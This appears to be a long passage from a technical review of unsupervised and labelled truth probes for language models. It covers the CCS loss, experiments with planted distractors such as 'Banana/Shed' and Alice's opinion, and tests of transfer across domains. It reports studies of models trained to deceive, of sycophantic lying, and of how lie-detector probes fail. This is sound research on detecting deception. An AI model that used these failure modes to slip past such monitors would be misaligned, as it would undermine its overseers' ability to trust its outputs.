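Confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

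We can make any probe match any list of answers by subtracting both of its readings from 1 only where its answer differs from the list. Readings of 0.95 and 0.10, for example, become 0.05 and 0.90.

1. The new readings add up to 2 − p⁺ − p⁻, so their distance from 1 is the same as before but in the opposite direction. Squaring removes the sign, so the consistency loss is unchanged.
2. The four numbers in the confidence loss are the same four in a different order, so their minimum is unchanged.
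3. The averaged prediction *a* becomes 1 − *a*, which reverses the answer (unless *a* is exactly 0.5).

In the example, the corrected loss is 0.005 both before and after the change. There are more than a million possible lists of answers to twenty questions, and for any given probe, each list can be produced by a probe with the same loss. The loss alone therefore does not indicate how accurate a probe is.

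### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express these functions or that training would find them. Representing whether a question has an even number of letters is unlikely to help a model, so its activations may not contain that information for a probe to detect.

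A probe also cannot reach zero loss by using only a feature of the question, such as its number of letters. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so the probe would give them the same reading and have a loss of at least 0.20. It needs a feature that combines the question with the answer, such as "the answer is Yes and the number of letters is even, or the answer is No and the number of letters is odd". Some combinations are much more natural than this. For instance, if a prompt mentions someone's opinion, a model may well represent whether the answer agrees with it. Farquhar and colleagues planted such opinions in prompts to test this.

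Training tends to favour some probes over others that fit equally well, and this inductive bias determines which probe it finds. The prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure all affect this bias. The theorems show that a low loss need not reflect the model's knowledge, but CCS could still work if training usually favours truth over other features.

Experiments show both outcomes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on simple factual statements and their negations, using Meta's LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The losses were between 0.003 and 0.013, similar to or lower than the accurate probe's loss in the table of losses, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At one layer, the average reading was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for those with one, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Normalisation is meant to prevent this by giving the two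 groups the same average. On the training data, no linear probe can then put all of one group above all of the other. But the reported probes had an extra layer of 100 units, which can separate groups with equal averages. This probably explains the negation detector, but not the low accuracy in general, since Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from other set-ups.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used linear probes on the smaller Llama-2-7b and got much better results on some datasets. Accuracy was 99% on statements about the locations of cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, but only 59% on COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning about cause and effect, and 54% on RTE, a test of recognizing whether one passage implies another.

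### How much the consistency loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tested a method without either loss. After normalisation, they subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair. They found the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component) and answered each question according to which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This method's average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

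When a method uses only the difference between the two activations in a contrast pair, every direction gives answers that are consistent under negation. If the difference has a score of z along some direction, reversing the order of the pair gives −z, and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z. Consistency therefore cannot help choose between directions, and the choice depends on which feature varies most.

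Schouten and Bloem trained probes on one loss at a time to measure what each contributes. The table gives average accuracy over 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

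Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) loses far more accuracy without its confidence loss than without its consistency loss. A probe's outputs are confident only when its weighted sums of activations are far from zero, so the confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency loss alone favours directions along which they hardly vary, because every output is then close to 0.5 and the two outputs for a pair add up to about 1 whatever the texts mean. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent this without the confidence loss by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions with no variation, but accuracy stayed low.

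Consistency still matters when truth is not the most prominent feature. When Schouten and Bloem used the activation at the full stop after the answer, the principal-component method fell to between 51% and 56% on comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews, while CCS stayed above 90% on all three. The differences still encoded truth, but as the second or fourth principal component. The consistency loss evidently helped the probes avoid more prominent directions that did not reverse between "Yes" and "No".

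Schouten and Bloem therefore recommend measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of a pair's two activations along a direction. One of their measures is:

Σ(s⁺ + s⁻)² / Σ((s⁺)² + (s⁻)²)

The ratio is 0 if the two positions always cancel, 2 if they are always equal, and about 1 if they are unrelated. A direction with little variation gets no advantage, because the numerator and the denominator shrink together. An exact calculation finds the best direction without random starts and also ranks all the others. A similar measure that uses differences instead of ratios performed about equally well, and both matched CCS where CCS was reliable.

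The ranking also helps explain the failure on COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. With the difference measure, the top direction tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. For a host who served dinner, it separated "his guests went hungry" from "his guests were gracious". The second direction picked the more plausible option 70% of the time. The search for consistent directions therefore ranked pleasantness above truth, even though pleasantness was an ordinary feature of the dataset that nobody had planted.

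### Adding more rules of logic

CCS uses only the rule for negation, so an obvious improvement is to add more rules. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) propose a loss that covers any number of related claims. It measures how far the probe's readings are from the closest set of credences that obeys the laws of probability. For a claim and its negation, using twice the squared distance as the measure gives exactly the consistency loss of Burns and colleagues.

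The new loss also detects errors that the negation rule misses. Suppose a probe reads 0.7 for "it will be warm", 0.6 for "it will be rainy" and 0.1 for "it will be warm and rainy". Each reading could be consistent with the reading for its negation. But if the probability of warmth is 0.7 and that of rain is 0.6, the probability of both must be at least 0.3. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.63, 0.53 and 0.17. Each differs from the probe's reading by about 0.067, so the loss is 2 × 3 × 0.067², or about 0.027.

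Hess and Levine would also apply the loss to several probes at once, for example one for each layer of the model, and to several wordings of each claim. If no coherent set of credences comes close to all the readings, the model may have no settled belief about the claims, or the probes may have missed it. Choosing a replacement for the confidence loss is harder. One option they suggest is penalising readings that leave a lot of uncertainty about which combination of claims is true.

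Requiring probes to obey more rules of logic than negation would eliminate nearly all the arbitrary classifiers in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems. From two basic statements, A and B, we can build 16 claims that differ in meaning, such as "A and B" and "A or not B". These form eight pairs of a claim and its negation. If negation is the only rule, a probe can label either claim in each pair true, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort the claims into true and false. If all the rules of logic apply, there are only four, one for each combination of truth values for A and B. With three basic statements, the number falls from 2¹²⁸ to eight, so a probe that classified claims by an arbitrary feature, such as their number of letters, would almost certainly break the rules.

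### Why logic cannot pick out the actual world

The few assignments that remain correspond to possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. A probe could output 1 for every claim that is true in some world *w* and 0 for every claim that is false there.

- "Not A" is true in *w* exactly when A is false in *w*, so the two readings add up to 1.
- "A and B" is true in *w* exactly when both A and B are, so it gets a 1 only if both parts do.
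- "A or B" is true in *w* exactly when at least one of them is, so it gets a 0 only if both parts do.

All other combinations can be built from these three, so the probe obeys every rule of logic. Its readings are also as confident as possible. This holds whether or not *w* is the actual world, so any loss based only on logic and confidence gives a probe that tracks truth in *w* the same perfect score as one that tracks actual truth.

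The same holds for credences between 0 and 1. Hess and Levine cite a result that a set of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the assignments for different worlds. This is because a coherent credence in rain, for example, is the total probability of the worlds where it rains. In the weather example there are four worlds, in which the three claims have the values (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Plotted as points in space, these are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the coherent credences are the points on or inside it. A rule of logic can exclude points outside the tetrahedron but never one of its corners. Rewarding confidence pushes the readings towards a corner, but not specifically towards the one that matches the actual weather.

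Levinstein and Herrmann reach the same conclusion by a less convincing argument. They note that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1. But CCS applies the same probe to a claim and its negation, and a probe for common belief would output 0 for both when people have no opinion, as with the number of stars in the Milky Way. Such a probe can therefore violate even the negation rule, which a probe for truth in another possible world always satisfies.

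Only facts from outside logic can narrow the choice between worlds. In the La Paz example, logic leaves seven of the eight possible patterns. If we also require the probe to classify as true the claim that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes, three patterns remain. If we add the claim that La Paz is higher than Lima, only the correct pattern remains. These two requirements are labels, which the method was supposed to avoid. But together they imply the cooking claim, which nobody had to label, so consistency can extend a small number of labels to other claims.

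Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with more consistency rules will avoid crude distractions but may still find the beliefs of a character the model is simulating. When several features satisfy every rule, the loss does not distinguish between them, so the result depends on which one is most prominent in the activations.

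## Experiments that plant a distracting feature

Researchers test whether unsupervised probes detect truth or some other feature by adding a second feature to the training texts. They assign this feature at random, so it is unrelated to the right answers, and then compare the probe's answers with both the planted feature and the right answers. A probe that has learned only the planted feature will answer about half of the original questions correctly.

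Farquhar and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2023. They used T5 (11 billion parameters), a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters). The questions came from IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and DBpedia (short texts to sort by topic). They tested CCS, k-means (which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters), and the principal-component method. They trained each method 50 times from different random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

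### Banana and Shed

The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, all three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well with the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the extra word was added. The principal-component method and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy.

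This is surprising at first, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, and CCS needs a feature that differs between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how CCS can still detect the word. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive, then Banana", separately from the features themselves. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" and "negative" texts differ by 5 when "Banana" follows and by 1 when "Shed" follows. Normalisation subtracts the average difference, 3, which leaves +2 for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair, so the direction separates the two words perfectly. If the normalised differences along the direction for the right answer are only +1 or −1, the word is the more prominent feature.

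Laurito and colleagues also show why prominence lowers the CCS loss. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two activations along a direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which makes the probe's readings confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the readings consistent. A direction along which paired activations differ a lot therefore tends to have a low loss, whatever it represents. Schouten and Bloem found the same tendency in the confidence loss. Probes they trained on that loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance, where 1 would mean the same direction.

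The results varied by model and dataset. On DBpedia with Chinchilla, the right answer was more prominent than the added word, and the principal-component method and k-means still found the answer. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the added word than the other two models, although some of its CCS probes still learned the word. On DBpedia with the original T5, the unsupervised methods were near chance, but a probe trained with labels could do the task. The activations therefore contained the information, but it was probably not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

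### Alice's opinion

Few real datasets contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so the second experiment used a person's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and then asked "What do you think?" On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups.

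One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5. The instruction-trained T5 needed several, and Farquhar and colleagues used five for their main results on it.

The probes may have detected Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. In each pair, one text repeats the word Alice used and the other does not, so a probe could get the same score by detecting whether two words match. The probe may also have tracked likelihood, because everyone in the prompt copies Alice, which makes agreement with her the most likely continuation. All three explanations count against the probe as a truth detector, but only the first involves a simulated viewpoint.

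A third experiment made the opinion implicit. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always choosing the wrong topic when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers on these texts but did well on the rest, so they had not failed at the task in general. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on both kinds of text, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

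Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on texts about companies, and none gave Alice's answers. They suspect that models of this size do not represent her implied opinion prominently enough for CCS to find. Her opinion did affect the models' output, however. When the models were asked to continue the prompt, accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. Much of this drop is correct role-play, since the prompt asks what Alice will answer. Unsupervised probes are meant to recover the right answer even when the model predicts a wrong one, and the principal-component method did so here, classifying every company text correctly on Mistral.

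### Changing the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues' last prompt experiment did not plant a distracting feature. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and compared a plain prompt with two others. One told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The other described a "Professor Smith" who was given the same instructions, and then presented the professor's answers. Both prompts made the unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla, but the results were less systematic on the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a probe for knowledge. This argument is slightly too strong, because an instruction to read questions literally can change what an ambiguous question means.

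Laurito and colleagues thought TruthfulQA had too many ambiguous questions, so they repeated the test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. The accuracy of the principal-component method rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either of the other prompts, and that of CCS rose from 66% to 73% and 76%. Probes trained with labels scored 81% with all three prompts, so the activations contained about as much information about truth under each one. The instructions seem to have changed mainly how prominent that information was, and nobody could have known which prompt was best without labels.

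### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair called cluster normalisation. It has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Anything that reverses between the two texts, including truth, should cancel, while features they share, such as "Banana", remain.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of groups in advance.
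3. Normalise the pairs in each group separately, then train the probe as usual.

In the numerical example, this subtracts 5 from the Banana pairs and 1 from the Shed pairs. Both groups end up at zero along the distracting direction, and the right answer still moves them by +1 or −1 along its own direction. The table gives average accuracy on review sentiment for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, clustered |
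|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

The repair closed over half of the accuracy gap between CCS and the labelled probe. It usually helped on the five other models too, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words, and it made the results worse on Phi-2 in the Alice experiment. It made no difference to the effect of changing the instructions, because the prompt was the same for every question and there was nothing to cluster.

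Ordinary normalisation removes the truth signal if every question has the same answer, and this method has the same weakness within each cluster. A cluster could contain as few as five pairs, and if answers are evenly balanced, five random pairs will all have the same answer about 6% of the time (1 in 16).

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on mathematics problems where a professor endorsed one of the two solutions. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. A likely reason is that the professor's answer was a different number in each problem. "Alice thinks it is positive" appears word for word in half the prompts and should form a distinct cluster, but the model has to infer that the professor agrees with Response 1.

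### Mathematics, politics and online comments

Canavan and colleagues wanted distractions closer to those in real data. They used Llama 3.1 models without chat training, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version, and tested prompting methods as well as probes. One prompting method asks the model directly. Another, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label some examples, adds those labels to the prompt for the next round, and repeats. They also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on simple labeled statements that one number is larger than another, hoping it would work on harder questions.

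Their first test used GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The researchers then added a distinguishing feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random.

| Planted feature | Change to the prompt | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor gives the same answer as one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
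| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three to the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately from the damage. The ranking is partly reassuring, because it shows that not every regularity in the prompts distracts a probe.

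The second test used a distracting feature that was already in the data. The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better, except for those from ensembles of principal components. Prompting methods also failed, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Salience may not fully explain these results, because a statement's leaning is often clear from its wording, while its accuracy may depend on a budget figure or a voting record that a small model never learned.

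The third test used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites that people have rated for several kinds of incivility. When the question was whether a comment was toxic, the methods' answers mostly matched the toxicity ratings. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting still matched the toxicity ratings about as well as the explicitness ratings, or better.

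These results are probably optimistic because Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose each unsupervised probe's direction. They also took all activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems, and finding that layer requires labels. However, the T5 results suggest that models trained to follow instructions may be harder to distract than the base models tested here.

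### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Normalisation should remove the truth signal when every training question has the same answer, so unsupervised probes should do badly if their training solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

When Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions from 0% to 100%, only half of this prediction came true. CCS and the principal-component method did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, but they did as well or better with only incorrect ones.

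The argument about normalisation applies equally to both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. The difference may arise because incorrect solutions vary more in how wrong they look to the model. If some are blatantly wrong and others nearly right, subtracting the average leaves variation along the truth direction, whereas correct solutions may all look much the same. Nobody has tested this explanation.

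The asymmetry is inconvenient because someone checking a capable model's work would usually have mostly correct answers to train on, which is the harmful case. Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data with rough labels from a weak classifier, but that classifier could itself follow a feature more salient than correctness.

### Confidence where there is no fact

Canavan and colleagues' mixture of mathematics problems and political claims tests whether methods give intermediate scores to questions with no factual answer. The political claims were normative, such as that the right to bear arms deserves recognition as a fundamental liberty. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured what share of the variation in scores came from variation among the mathematics scores:

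Relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

G is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on politics, and μ is the average of each set. The result is 100% if a method gives correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and every political claim the same score halfway between. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a result below 60% means the variance of the political scores is more than two thirds that of the mathematics scores.

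A low result can also arise without confident political judgments. Suppose that both sets of scores have a variance of 4 but their averages are 4 apart. The result is then 2/(2 + 2 + 4), or 25%, because half of the variation comes from the difference between mathematics and politics. CCS failed in this way, by learning which dataset a claim came from. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Only the bootstrapped prompting failure is overconfidence in the ordinary sense. The CCS failure is partly a product of the artificial mixture, as they acknowledge. Real collections of claims from different subjects would offer a similar shortcut, however.

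### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was ensembling, which relies on truth being one of a model's prominent features, even if it isn't the most prominent. They combined 128 or 256 directions, either random or taken from the ranking of principal components. In one version, they added each new direction's answers to the vote unchanged if they matched the existing ensemble's on more than half of the examples, and reversed them otherwise.

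The second remedy adds easy labelled data. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary labelled loss for the number comparisons. Another keeps the ensemble but weights each direction by its AUROC on the number comparisons, so steeply that a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. This should help particularly when the distracting feature is political leaning, because there is no reason to expect a direction that tracks political leaning to separate true number comparisons from false ones.

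Only ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR, but they still picked up toxicity on Civil Comments and were too confident about normative claims. The single probe with the combined loss failed all three tests. Giving every direction in an ensemble equal variance, to keep the most prominent ones from dominating, reduced accuracy when the professor's opinion was present. Canavan and colleagues conclude that both remedies help only partially and unreliably, and that a failure could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to reveal it.

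### Newer tests of probes with labels

Two papers from September 2026 show that labels do not remove the problem if the distracting feature always matches the truth in the labelled data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival its opposite. With allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot learn to tell them apart. On a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked almost every pair of examples in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of the input, but the information was clearly still in the model.

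von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against three rivals in separate tests. In the likelihood test, the context rewards wrong answers, which makes them the likelier continuation. In the persona test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief. In the compliance test, the model must answer in square brackets, and the texts pair a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for two earlier probes and for their own.

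| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled statements about cities and translations | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Principal components of honest and untruthful instructions | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Labelled facts, including answers that defy instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe that von Klinski and colleagues tried failed at least one test, and nearly all scored far below 0.5 on compliance. Their own probe passed because its training data included true answers that broke the instructions and false ones that followed them. This works better than the remedies Canavan and colleagues tried, but researchers have to know the rival feature in advance. On the newer Gemma 4 model, a probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 when true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a conspiracy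 theorist or a similar character. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that there are other rival features nobody has identified.

### Would linked claims have exposed these probes?

Experiments with planted features show that an unsupervised method can prefer a prominent feature to truth even when the model represents both. They don't measure how often this happens naturally, because researchers chose "Banana", Alice and the professor to distract the method. LIAR, Civil Comments and COPA are better evidence because their rival features, such as the pleasantness that outranked plausibility on COPA, were already in the data. But researchers picked LIAR and Civil Comments because each had a strong competing feature. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the best CCS probes scored only 67% on GSM8K and 63% on TruthfulQA without any planted feature. These scores don't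 settle how common the problem is, because either a distracting feature or a weak truth signal could explain them.

None of these experiments checked whether the probe's answers to linked questions from different subjects were consistent. For most of the planted features, such a check would probably have exposed a probe that tracked the feature instead of truth. If researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each of the three La Paz claims, a probe that read only the word would do no better than a coin flip, and would pass fifty such checks only about 0.1% of the time. A probe that read the professor's random endorsements would fail in the same way, because the professor would support a total in one problem and contradict it in the next.

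The randomness that makes these experiments easy to interpret therefore also makes their distractions easy to catch with a consistency check. Political leaning would be harder to catch, because left-wing claims can support one another. For example, "rent control lowers rents" and "lower rents reduce homelessness" together imply that rent control reduces homelessness. All three claims are more common on the left, so a probe for left-wing statements would accept them all and pass the check, whether or not they are true. A harder test would give Alice a full set of false opinions that are consistent across several subjects, then see whether any consistency check could distinguish a probe for her views from a probe for the truth.

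## Whether truth probes carry over between domains

A consistency check between physics and cooking needs readings from both subjects, and the result is easiest to interpret if one probe measures the same feature in each. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard requires such a probe. Researchers test for it by training a probe on labelled statements about one subject and scoring it on another. Results since 2023 range from perfect transfer to probes that misclassify nearly every statement.

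### The word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's probes worked well on whichever subject was left out of training, such as animals or chemical elements. But when Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, five of the first six did worse than chance on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes still did poorly on negated sentences after Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative version of every test sentence to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences about companies.

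In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the directions from false to true statements in Llama 2 models, using simple templated statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in somewhat later layers, and aligned with it later still. Statements that one number is larger or smaller than another also had opposite directions in this model, but they shared a direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

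Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are at work. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and in affirmative sentences close association goes with truth. In sentences with "not", it goes with falsehood. Suppose that truth shifts an activation by *a* along one axis and association shifts it by *b* along a perpendicular axis. The direction from false to true is then (a, b) for affirmative sentences and (a, −b) for negated ones, and the cosine of the angle between them is:

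(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine is −0.8 if association is three times as strong as truth, 0 if they are equally strong, and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong as association. The three stages in the 13-billion-parameter model are what we would expect if association is stronger at first and truth gradually overtakes it.

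This account also suggests that training a probe on both kinds of sentence would improve transfer. The average of (a, b) and (a, −b) is (a, 0), so the probe should ignore association. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved transfer. In the two larger models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were over 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word has a given English meaning.

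### Early layers and weak models

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced the negation failure through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement.

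Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that models represent truth along two directions, a general one that stays the same under negation and one that reverses, and they treated this as a lasting property of models. Their classifier, which used both directions, was 94% accurate on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues later found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated.

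Probing early layers can't explain the original failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements in each of six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama-2-7B, the probes didn't transfer in any of the six subjects. They transferred in four subjects with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, in five with Llama-3.1-70B and in all six with its chat version.

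The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success. A probe with no information about truth has an even chance of scoring above 0.5 on each subject, so it would succeed in at least four of six subjects about a third of the time (22/64). Larger models also don't always help. Marks and Tegmark's probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was 75% accurate on the negated statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter one. The choice of layer may be responsible, since models may shift from representing association to representing truth at different depths.

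A control experiment by Bao and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the probes depend on something the model learned. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on its activations, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. In later models, a single direction can work well on negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one to Qwen3-32B, and the direction's readings reversed under negation in all 12 testable cases, even after the model had been trained on false claims.

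### Harder statements and different instructions

Bao and colleagues also tested probes on sentences joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions and on trivia, and the probes again transferred better than chance. In one practical test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. The probe accepted about 80% of the model's answers, and 64% of those were correct. The probe was therefore useful as a filter, but it performed far worse than on simple statements, where its scores were near-perfect.

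Poulis and colleagues suspected that task difficulty limits transfer, so they kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement. One of their harder statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the transferred probe missed.

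Probes failed in a different way on arithmetic with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on these equations had an AUROC of just 0.59, so there was little linear information for any probe to detect. The model may not have worked out the answer, or it may have stored the result in a form that a linear probe can't read. Longer statements were also harder in this study, so length could account for some of the decline.

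The result of testing whether a model has a single truth direction depends on the prompt as well as the layer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the directions without the question, yet transfer improved. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to facts about cities without the question, but with it the average AUROC was 0.96.

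### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement.

| Kind of truth | Example that counts as true |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
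| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

They added two tests of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with an impressive biography had stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted a true statement as a lie because it broke the instruction.

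Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance, on both kinds of lying. The sycophancy result is consistent with the finding that inserting a professor's opinion into the prompt made unsupervised probes less accurate. The result on expectation-inverted lying is more surprising. Because the labels are reversed there, a probe for literal truth should score near 0, and a probe for compliance with the prompt should score near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither, so the probes must have been detecting something that the instruction to be dishonest disrupts.

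The good transfer among the five kinds also needs careful interpretation. If a probe labels "Frodo carried the ring to Mordor" true as readily as it does the sentence about boiling water, it isn't simply detecting whether a statement is true of the actual world, since Frodo never existed. It may be detecting agreement with the relevant text, which is mostly accurate for physics but is a novel in Frodo's case.

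### A probe that works everywhere

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all their datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset, including on both kinds of lying. Poor transfer between two domains therefore doesn't rule out a single direction that works for both, because the training data from one domain may not be enough to pick it out.

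However, the existence of such a direction doesn't prove the model has a general representation of truth. Suppose truth about geography moves activations only along one axis, and honesty towards a flattered user moves them only along another. A probe trained on only one domain, (1, 0) for geography or (0, 1) for flattery, would be at chance on the other. The combined probe (1, 1) would succeed on both, even though the model represents the two separately. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be sums of this kind.

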